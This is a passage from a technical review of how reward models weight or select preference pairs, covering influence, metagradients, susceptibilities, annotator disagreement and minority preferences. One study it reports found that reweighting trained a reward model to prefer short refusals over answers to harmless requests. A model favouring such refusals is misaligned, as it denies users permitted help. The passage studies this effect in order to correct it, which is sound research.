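| Correct instead of wrong, 240 words shorter | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.45 | +0.41 |
| Wrong instead of correct, 200 words shorter | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.45 | −0.41 |
| Equally correct, 220 words shorter | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct instead of wrong, 200 words longer | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.45 | +0.05 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the short correct answer lowers the target loss from 0.598 to 0.559, while one step on the short wrong answer raises it to 0.640. Any scheme based on p alone gives these two pairs the same weight, whether it boosts or discounts surprising pairs. The long correct answer agrees with the target but has little influence because the model already ranks that pair correctly with high confidence.

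In statistics, the full influence function estimates how the target loss would change if a developer removed the pair and retrained the model. It includes the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with an entry for every combination of two parameters. Nobody can invert that matrix for a large language model, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product above.

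### Pairs of middling influence

Zhang and colleagues tested whether high-influence pairs are the best to train on. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B on the training pairs for five epochs of DPO. After each epoch they calculated every training pair's influence, split the pairs into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately.

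The low-influence group raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. The high-influence group lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, even though the average margin kept growing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a few test pairs gain very wide margins while the margins of many others shrink. Only the middle group lowered the loss steadily.

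If influence measured usefulness perfectly, the high-influence group would have performed best. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators' subjective choices make the validation gradient only approximate, so the most extreme scores are the least reliable. Another possible reason is that influence predicts the effect of only one small step from one checkpoint. Pairs with very high influence probably have similar gradients, so after the model has trained on some of them, the rest may add little or make it overshoot.

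The same experiment gives some evidence about surprising pairs. Influence rose with the implicit reward margin, and the correlation reached 0.67 for the Llama model early in training. A wide margin means a small prediction error, which on its own would shrink a positive influence. The correlation must therefore come largely from how well each pair's gradient agreed with the validation gradient, so many of the pairs that surprised this model had gradients that opposed the validation gradient. By the fifth epoch the correlation had fallen to 0.06, and the margins probably reflected some memorization.

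### Loss difference and reducible loss

Exact influence took about ten hours to calculate for 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues propose a substitute that takes five minutes. They train an auxiliary model on the validation set and calculate

loss difference = loss under the current model − loss under the auxiliary model.

If the auxiliary model were one small gradient step away from the current one, this difference would be proportional to influence. In practice the auxiliary model is many steps away, but the two scores still had a correlation of up to 0.77 for the Qwen model.

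The formula closely resembles reducible loss, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2022 for choosing training examples in general. They reasoned that a high-loss example is worth training on only if a model trained on held-out data has a lower loss on it. An example with invented numbers shows how this separates equally surprising pairs.

| Pair | Loss under the current model | Loss under the auxiliary model | Difference |
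|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, skill not yet learned | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Wrong label | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Correct label, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

When annotators really disagree, favouring high differences has the same drawback as dropping the hardest pairs. For example, 70% of annotators might prefer response A while the current model is undecided and the auxiliary model has learned the right frequency. A label for A would then have a difference of 0.34 and a label for B a difference of −0.51, so keeping only the pairs with positive differences would discard every minority label.

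Mindermann and colleagues select the examples with the highest reducible loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues keep those in the middle range. Zhang and colleagues also require a pair's implicit reward margin to fall in the middle range, because the two scores make different errors. The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, matched selection by exact influence better than either score alone. To use it, a developer trains the current model for one epoch, trains the auxiliary model, selects the pairs, and then trains for two epochs on the selection.

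The main experiments used DPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss, on five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows some of the DPO results on AlpacaEval prompts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the same model before preference training, as judged by another language model. All four selection methods kept 64% of the training pairs.

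| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Best GPT-4 scores | 81.1 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| Best reward model scores | 83.8 | 69.4 | 70.9 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 | 76.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that training on a selected 50% to 64% of the pairs raised win rate by an average of 13.58% relative to training on all of them, across all models, tests and both training methods. In percentage points, the average gain in their results table is about 9. Random selection did about as well as the full data or slightly worse in the table above, so the benefit didn't come from training on fewer pairs.

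The comparison favours LossDiff-IRM in one respect. The method trains its auxiliary model on 12,227 validation pairs that the "full data" baseline never trains on. A developer without a selection method would have added those pairs to the training set.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a preference pair's value depends on the model. The pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models came from the same family, and choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen. These results are good evidence against using one fixed quality score for every model. They are weaker evidence for the stronger claim that a pair can help one model and harm another, because two selections can also differ in pairs that have little effect on either model.

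### Metagradients

Influence measures a pair's effect over one training step, but that effect also depends on what the model learns afterwards. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learn a weight for every pair by differentiating through long stretches of training.

1. Give every pair a weight of one and divide a training run into segments, usually ten.
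2. Train the reward model through one segment with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Measure the loss on the target set.
4. Calculate the derivative of that loss with respect to each pair's weight, working back through every optimizer step in the segment. These derivatives form the metagradient.
5. Lower the weights with positive derivatives, raise those with negative ones, and set any negative weight to zero.
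6. Continue to the next segment with the new weights. At the end of the run, return the model to its starting point, keep the weights, and begin another run.

If the segment were one plain gradient step, the derivative for a pair would be −η times its influence, measured just after the step. With a longer segment, the derivatives also capture interactions between pairs, such as when training on an early pair makes a later one redundant. Driss and colleagues found that very short segments significantly harmed performance, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of learned weights.

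The main comparison used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 155,577 pairs from Arena, a platform where users compare chatbots. The target data were mathematics, science and coding pairs, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking answers. The comparison used 6,796 of these target pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The learned weights reached a test loss of 0.578, 15% below unweighted training. The next best method was TRAK, which estimates each pair's contribution and drops the least useful ones, with a loss of 0.619.

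A model that gave every label a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693. Unweighted training reached about 0.68, so the general Arena pairs had barely lowered the loss on specialist questions. Loss also depends on calibration, and some of the improvement may come from more suitable margins instead of better rankings. The target loss is the ordinary log loss, so it penalizes weights that distort probabilities on the target, which is an advantage over focal loss and other fixed rules.

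The selection methods failed badly when they kept few pairs. With the top 10%, test loss was 1.02 for TRAK and above 1.7 for two simpler influence methods. In the pairs selected by one of these, TracIn, the shorter response was preferred 80.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the full data. If a model favors longer responses, pairs in which the shorter one is preferred have large errors and can all appear helpful. Training mostly on those pairs may teach the model to favor shorter responses instead. Driss and colleagues consider this reliance on length a plausible cause of the failure but didn't test it directly.

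A developer who has target pairs could train on them instead of using them to learn weights. Driss and colleagues compared both uses and a mixture. The best result at every data size came from keeping 250 target pairs for learning weights and adding the rest to the training set.

The theoretical argument for weighting uses linear regression with more features than examples, where half of the training labels contain a small systematic error. Fine-tuning on a few clean examples can't remove that error completely, but the same examples are enough to identify a subset of the training data that doesn't contain it. The proof assumes a search that always finds the best subset, which gradient descent on weights doesn't guarantee.

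### Bots, synthetic labels and larger models

Driss and colleagues also mixed Arena's human pairs with 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These examples could harm an unweighted model, especially when there were few human pairs to dilute them. The learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. The weights of the flagged examples gradually fell during training, although the method had no information about which examples were flagged.

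The weights also helped with machine-made labels. Gemini 3 Flash relabelled the Arena pairs and agreed with the human label 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human-labelled pairs without weights gave a worse model than the human labels alone, but weighting the mixture gave the best model.

The target can be a measure other than a loss. In one experiment, it was how closely the ranking of chatbots by average reward matched their ranking on Arena's leaderboard. The table gives the rank correlation on held-out chatbots.

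| Training loss | Target for the weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 0.541 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry loss | 0.565 |
| Bradley-Terry | Leaderboard order | 0.625 |
| Leaderboard order | None | 0.325 |

Leaderboard order worked poorly as a training loss but well as a target for choosing weights. On nine other splits of the chatbots, weighting toward the leaderboard raised the median correlation from 0.83 to 0.95.

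Learning the weights requires repeating training many times, so it is useful to be able to reuse them. Weights from the 0.5-billion-parameter model lowered the test loss of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without further metagradient calculations. Driss and colleagues also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from numerical representations of its prompt and responses. The formula has 4,609 parameters regardless of the number of pairs. They fitted it with 45,000 human pairs and applied it to the full set of about 155,000, and the resulting weights again improved all three larger models.

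This is consistent with the finding that a pair's value depends on the model. All these models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Zhang and colleagues found that selections overlapped most between models in the same family.

These results don't show whether the learned weights favour surprising pairs. Driss and colleagues report that the weights of bot examples fell, but not how weights relate to a pair's loss or margin. Plotting weight against loss or margin would allow a direct comparison with the fixed rules based on p. All seven authors have commercial affiliations, three with Hiddenweights and four with Arena, which supplied the preference data.

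### Susceptibilities and stylistic bias

A target can also describe a fault to remove. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to weaken a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. They used RM-Bench, which has three difficulty levels. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

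They first trained Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs in the ordinary way. They then used a random sampling procedure to produce many slightly different versions of the trained model, all of which still fitted the training data well. For each training pair, they calculated how its loss varied with the RM-Bench losses across these versions. The susceptibility is

−covariance(RM-Bench loss, pair's loss − average training loss).

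If three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a pair and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the Hard comparisons, the covariance is 0.02. Ignoring the average training loss, the pair's susceptibility is −0.02. The negative sign means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Wang and colleagues then set a target of raising the Easy loss and lowering the Normal and Hard losses, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this shift and retrained the model from the start. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. In a more detailed version, they set separate targets for five subject areas. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five seeds.

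| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The simple target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. It is the best measure of how well the model judges content, because style can't help or hurt there. So the new weights greatly reduced the model's reliance on style without making it a better judge of content. That may still be useful to a developer worried about a language model padding its answers.

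The weights did more than penalize length. Pairs whose preferred response was longer tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues replaced the weights with ones based on length alone, the model overshot and did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, with a much larger loss on *RewardBench 2*.

The simple target also had a serious side effect. Accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for harmless requests that sound risky but that a model should answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause among the training pairs. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% had negative weights, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. Setting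 all 2,112 weights back to one removed about two thirds of the drop and left the Hard improvement intact.

The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, the bias-countering dataset that DORM gave a low weight. Wang and colleagues gave OffsetBias pairs extra weight on average. The two studies used different models, but the obvious explanation for the different weights is that they measured usefulness on different targets.

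The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. They added only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which again suggests that the values transfer better within a model family than between families. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. SteerRM, an alternative method, suppresses formatting features inside a trained network without retraining it, with reported Hard gains of up to 13.2 points on other reward models.

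The theory covers only small weight changes, but the changes here were large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives a direction for the changes, and that the evidence that this direction is still useful for large changes comes from experiments.

### Weighting towards the current policy's responses

A developer can also use a target that requires no trusted labels. Reward models usually learn from responses that a language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, or policy, it starts to write responses unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives more weight to existing pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to write.

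The importance weight of a pair is

[π(a) × π(b)] / [π₀(a) × π₀(b)],

where a and b are the two responses, π gives their probabilities under the current policy, and π₀ gives them under the original one. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair has a weight of 4. If one has become twice as likely and the other half as likely, the weight is 1. Averaged over pairs from the original policy, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current one.

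This weight stays the same when the label is swapped so, unlike weights based on p, it doesn't upset the balance between annotators who disagree. It also doesn't help with wrong labels. The weighting matters only because a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere. Given enough data, a model that could do so would end up with the same margins under any positive weights.

The exact weights become too extreme to use for long responses. If each token in two 50-token responses becomes 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the ratio to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. Ratios for whole responses can be far more extreme than a million, so the weights still differ, but most of the correction is lost.

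Their procedure alternates between PPO and retraining the reward model with new weights. They tested it mainly on summarizing Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human annotators and also judged the final summaries. With Pythia 1B, the new method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds.

Much of this improvement seems to come from another change, measuring the KL penalty at each stage from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the language model move further. A separate experiment with one seed tested the changes individually.

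| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the three-stage version. Importance weighting can account for at most the other 4.2, and ordinary PPO's results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds. Weakening the usual penalty didn't match the full method, so the reweighting may well contribute, but how much is unclear from a single run.

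### The trusted set

The main objection to weighting by measured effect is that it depends on the quality of the target set. If a developer can't tell whether a surprising label is right, the method replaces that judgment with a comparison to the few thousand labels in the target set, which may also have faults. Importance weighting avoids this problem only because it doesn't account for label quality.

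Learned weights can also overfit the target. Driss and colleagues saw this when they weighted all 155,577 Arena pairs for a target of 3,000 expert-level pairs, which meant more than 50 adjustable weights for every target pair. The first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while the target loss kept falling. The same thing happened in two of the mixtures with bot data. On the larger mathematics, science and coding target, the test loss fell almost without interruption. To limit overfitting, they stop the updates early, using a separate set of 100 pairs to choose the stopping point. The formula with 4,609 parameters should also reduce overfitting, since it can't adjust each pair's weight independently.

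The RM-Bench results are harder to assess because Wang and colleagues used the benchmark both to set the weights and to measure the improvement. They also consulted *RewardBench 2* when choosing the target and the size of the weight changes, so neither test was fully held out. The detailed target raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the *RewardBench 2* score by 4.3, three times the drop with the simple target. One would expect this if a more precise target improved the fit to RM-Bench but worsened performance elsewhere.

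Weighting by influence can still work when some of the target's labels are randomly wrong. When Zhang and colleagues swapped 10% to 40% of their validation labels, performance fell as the error rate rose, but in many cases the selected pairs still beat the full data. This is partly because random errors can shrink every influence without changing its sign. If a random share r of the target labels are wrong, the average contribution of a target pair to v falls from 1 − p to 1 − p − r. In the example at the start of this section, 40% wrong labels would reduce that contribution from 0.45 to 0.05. Every influence would shrink to a ninth of its size, but the short correct answer would still count as helpful and the short wrong answer as harmful.

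A consistent bias in the target is more dangerous. Suppose the correct answers in the target pairs are 100 words longer than the wrong ones. The reward model's margin on these pairs is then 1.2 and its error is 0.23, and the target gradient favours length as much as correctness. The influence of the short correct answer changes from +0.41 to −0.29, so the method would give less weight to a pair that could have corrected the model. Collecting more target pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. A developer would need target pairs in which the correct answer isn't the longer one, and would have to suspect the bias beforehand to know to collect them.

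## Whether surprising labels are mistakes, disagreements or gaps in the model

Suppose a reward model gives a pair's label a probability of 0.1. The annotator may have made a mistake, in which case the low probability is justified and training should discount the label. Or one annotator in ten may really prefer that response, in which case 0.1 is correct and training should leave it there. The annotator may also have noticed something the model can't yet detect, such as an error in a proof. Most other people would then agree with the label, and training should raise its probability close to 1.

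Discounting surprising examples makes most sense when their labels are mistakes, the ordinary loss when annotators disagree, and extra weight when the model has gaps in what it has learned. Leaving out hard pairs makes most sense when the model is too small to close those gaps. The probability p does not distinguish these cases, and most datasets lack the information that would. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or combine several annotators' labels into one.

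### How often annotators disagree

*TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples, compared with 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors.

Agreement rates don't show why annotators disagree. If everyone had the same preferences but picked the wrong response at random 16% of the time, two annotators would agree on 73% of pairs. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes and the population split 84 to 16 on every pair.

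In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels in the datasets MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

Random mistakes could produce similar rates of disagreement. If annotators with identical preferences each picked the wrong response 10% of the time, a group of four would fail to agree on 34% of pairs, and a group of three on 27%. Stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The table lists the most common causes.

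| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which can reasonably be read in two ways. One response describes itself as a robust database, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input.

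Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because its error category covers faults in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge differently, and no category covers careless choices. Two responses nearly always differ in length or formatting, so a reader can usually find a plausible reason for a label that the annotator chose by mistake. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

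Better instructions can remove some disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) revised its guidelines after pilot tests, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats removable disagreement as noise, and differences that come from annotators' beliefs and experiences as signal worth recording.

Individual annotators can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave on similar prompts and counted differences of 15 points or more as conflicts. The median annotator had conflicts on over half of these prompt pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from each person's answers varying from one time to the next.

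Estimates also depend on how a paper defines disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the word only when annotators rank the responses in the same order but rate them differently. The reversals that Zhang and colleagues count as diverging preferences would not fit that definition.

### Audits of suspicious labels

Audits start from labels that already look doubtful. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used a data valuation method to flag 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set. Three language models then judged whether the labels were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed errors in 191 pairs, at least two of the models did in 118, and all three did in 38. The estimated error rate among the flagged pairs therefore ranges from 42% to 8%, depending on how many judges must agree. Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, and they differed mainly in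 how readily they called a label wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025) tested human labels by training a reward model on them and flipping every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summarization dataset. DPO models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The paper infers that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

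That inference, like the one from relabelling HH-RLHF with ten reward models, holds only if the final evaluation doesn't favour the majority's preferences. If it does, flipping a sincere minority's labels would also improve the score. Neither this test nor the one that flipped the hardest 40% of labels can identify which surprising labels were mistakes.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models with human guidance relabelled a set of human-verified preference pairs. Their labels matched the originals on 87% of objective preferences and 77% of subjective ones. If the relabelling was equally careful for both kinds, the 10-point difference roughly measures how much taste adds to disagreement. The mismatches on the other 13% of objective preferences could be mistakes by either set of annotators.

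### How reward models score split pairs

In theory, a reward model trained with the ordinary loss handles disagreement by predicting how often annotators choose each response. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B. They trained some on the majority's label and others on every annotator's label, then checked whether narrow margins identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. The detection score is the chance that the model gives such a pair a narrower margin than a pair on which annotators agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

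| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

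The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every label. This seriously limits the case for the ordinary loss, because the loss leads a model to predict the right frequency only if the model can recognize which pairs divide people. A model that has mainly learned that detailed answers tend to win may be just as confident about a detailed answer that half of annotators find too long.

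The third model in the table gives each response a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single score. Suppose two responses have the same average reward. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If both are 1, it predicts 28% ties and about 14% strong preferences in each direction. A Bradley-Terry model would give a margin of zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues train on the full set of annotators' labels so that the model can learn this difference. The model detects divisive pairs better than a single-score model does, without losing accuracy, but its detection score of about 0.6 is too low to diagnose individual pairs reliably.

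### Preference strength as a weight

Annotators can also state how much better one response is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. They used strengths of 1, 2 and 3 for m in the loss

L = −m log p.

A surprising label at p = 0.1 has a gradient factor of 0.9 if the preference is slight and 2.7 if it is strong. Unlike a weight based on p, a weight based on preference strength uses information from outside the model. A strong preference is less likely to be a near-tie, so there is more reason to learn from it when the model predicts the opposite.

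The figures are *RewardBench* averages for Llama 3.1 70B trained on 6,766 pairs, starting either from the ordinary language model or from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | From the language model | From the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength subtracted from the margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength worked best from both starting points. When training started from the language model, it gained 3.2 points on Chat Hard and 2.7 on Safety but lost 1.9 on Reasoning. Each figure is a single score, so the gains of about one point need to be replicated. In the earlier tests of NormBT, weighting by rated differences helped one small model and hurt another. The results may differ because the ratings in those tests were converted from separate scores, while Wang and colleagues asked for direct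 comparisons. They report that converted ratings worked poorly for Bradley-Terry training in their early experiments.

They also removed most disagreement before training. They averaged only the three most similar labels for each pair. If three annotators call response B much better and a fourth calls response A better, the fourth label is discarded and the pair gets the maximum weight. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest labels were far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because the procedure discards labels that disagree. The experiment supports weighting pairs by preference strength when people agree, but doesn't test it on disputed pairs.

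### Pairs with large predicted differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also favour strong preferences, but they estimate the strength with a model. They train an initial reward model on all the data, calculate the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses, and keep the pairs with the largest differences. Because they ignore the sign, a pair with a difference of −3 ranks as high as one with a difference of +3. The method therefore keeps both the most expected and the most surprising pairs, and removes those whose responses receive similar scores.

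The experiments used HH-RLHF. Each figure is the percentage of 512 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Language model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
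| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

The selected subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. Choosing the best of several subset sizes by their test results inflates the scores in both subset columns, but the selected pairs still beat random ones by 6 to 11 points. Lin and colleagues report that results worsened when they kept too little data, and suggest that a model trained on very consistent pairs learns an oversimplified preference.

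Their theoretical argument is weaker. They compare the ordinary loss on one label with the loss expected over many annotators. For a pair with margin m, the two differ by (1 − p) × |m| in size, where p is the probability of the recorded label. At a margin of zero, the loss is 0.693 for either label and the difference is zero, so removing such pairs can't reduce it. This is hard to see in the paper's formula, which averages the two factors separately although both depend on the margin. The derivation also assumes that p is at least one half, which excludes every surprising label.

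Lin and colleagues found a better reason to remove undecided pairs in a separate check, where GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest predicted differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with the human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, it was unanimous for more than half and agreed with the label 83% of the time. Small differences therefore seem to indicate near-ties or noisy labels. In the top group, 17% of labels contradict GPT-4, and the selection rule provides no way to determine whether they are mistakes.

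The selected data also raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, while actual accuracy stayed about the same. Calibrated accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the labels, so a higher value means the model is more confident, but not necessarily better calibrated.

### When surprising labels come from a minority

Suppose the 80-20 split from the earlier length example reflects sincere tastes, with 80% of annotators preferring a detailed response and 20% a concise one. The reward model's input doesn't include who gave each label. The table shows where training converges under different losses, with the average log loss for each group.

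| Training loss | Probability for the detailed response | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Likelihood that assumes 10% flipped labels | 0.875 | 0.13 | 2.08 |
| Likelihood that assumes 20% flipped labels | moves towards 1 | moves towards 0 | grows without limit |
| Group-robust loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The ordinary loss preserves the 80-20 split in the model's predicted probability, but the detailed response still gets the higher score, so picking the highest-scoring of several responses would ignore the minority every time. Discounting surprising labels also removes the evidence that a minority exists. A group-robust loss minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. Here it makes each minority label count four times as much as a majority label, and the model gives both responses the same score.

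Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ran a similar 80-20 experiment with GPT-2. The majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but not short. In a larger experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and varied each group's share of the users.

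| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time the majority was twice the size of the minority. To avoid it, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group, without needing to know the groups in advance. Their method assigns each user to the model that best predicts all of that user's labels, retrains the models on their assigned users, and repeats. In their tests, it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. They then train the language model to raise the reward of the worst-served group.

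On one pair of groups, this gave win rates of 57.5% and 60.0% against the starting model. A single reward model trained on a 10 to 1 mix of the two groups' data gave 55.1% and 45.1%. The test had only 50 prompts, and some of the tastes were compatible, since a film review can be both positive and short. No single answer can satisfy people who want opposite things. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that the method serves the minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrinks.

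*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO and similar methods. Each time the algorithm draws a pair, it raises the weight of that pair's group in proportion to the loss, adjusting for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and multiplies the pair's gradient by its group's weight. Groups that have had high losses therefore count for more in later updates.

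Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, unlike in the table above, so a single model can learn a different preference for each group. A model trained with the ordinary loss could also learn this with enough data and capacity. Group weights help when one group has less data or is harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five seeds, their method gave a lower loss and higher accuracy for the country where the model performed worst than the same training without group weights. But they treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so minorities within a country had no influence.

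Group-robust weighting can also give extra weight to bad labels. If the 20% were bots, each of their labels would still count four times as much as a real user's. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance worst-group performance against the average.

A developer may not know which groups exist. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any unrecorded influence on a label. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% who need it and −1 unit to each of the others. Including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons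 would favor leaving it out. Weighting by stated strength on the HelpSteer2 scale wouldn't be enough to change the result, because strengths of 3 for the minority and 1 for the majority would give total weights of 0.6 and 0.8.

Their method also learns a distribution of rewards for each response, but needs only one label per pair. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. The drop reveals a hidden difference in the combined data, even though the model was trained without information about what that difference is.

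Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to avoid unsafe answers, by giving each response a score near the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The best version with this low scoring did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method is less reliable for individual pairs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier mean-and-variance model of this kind had detection scores of only 0.549 and 0.573.

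### Evidence that can separate the causes

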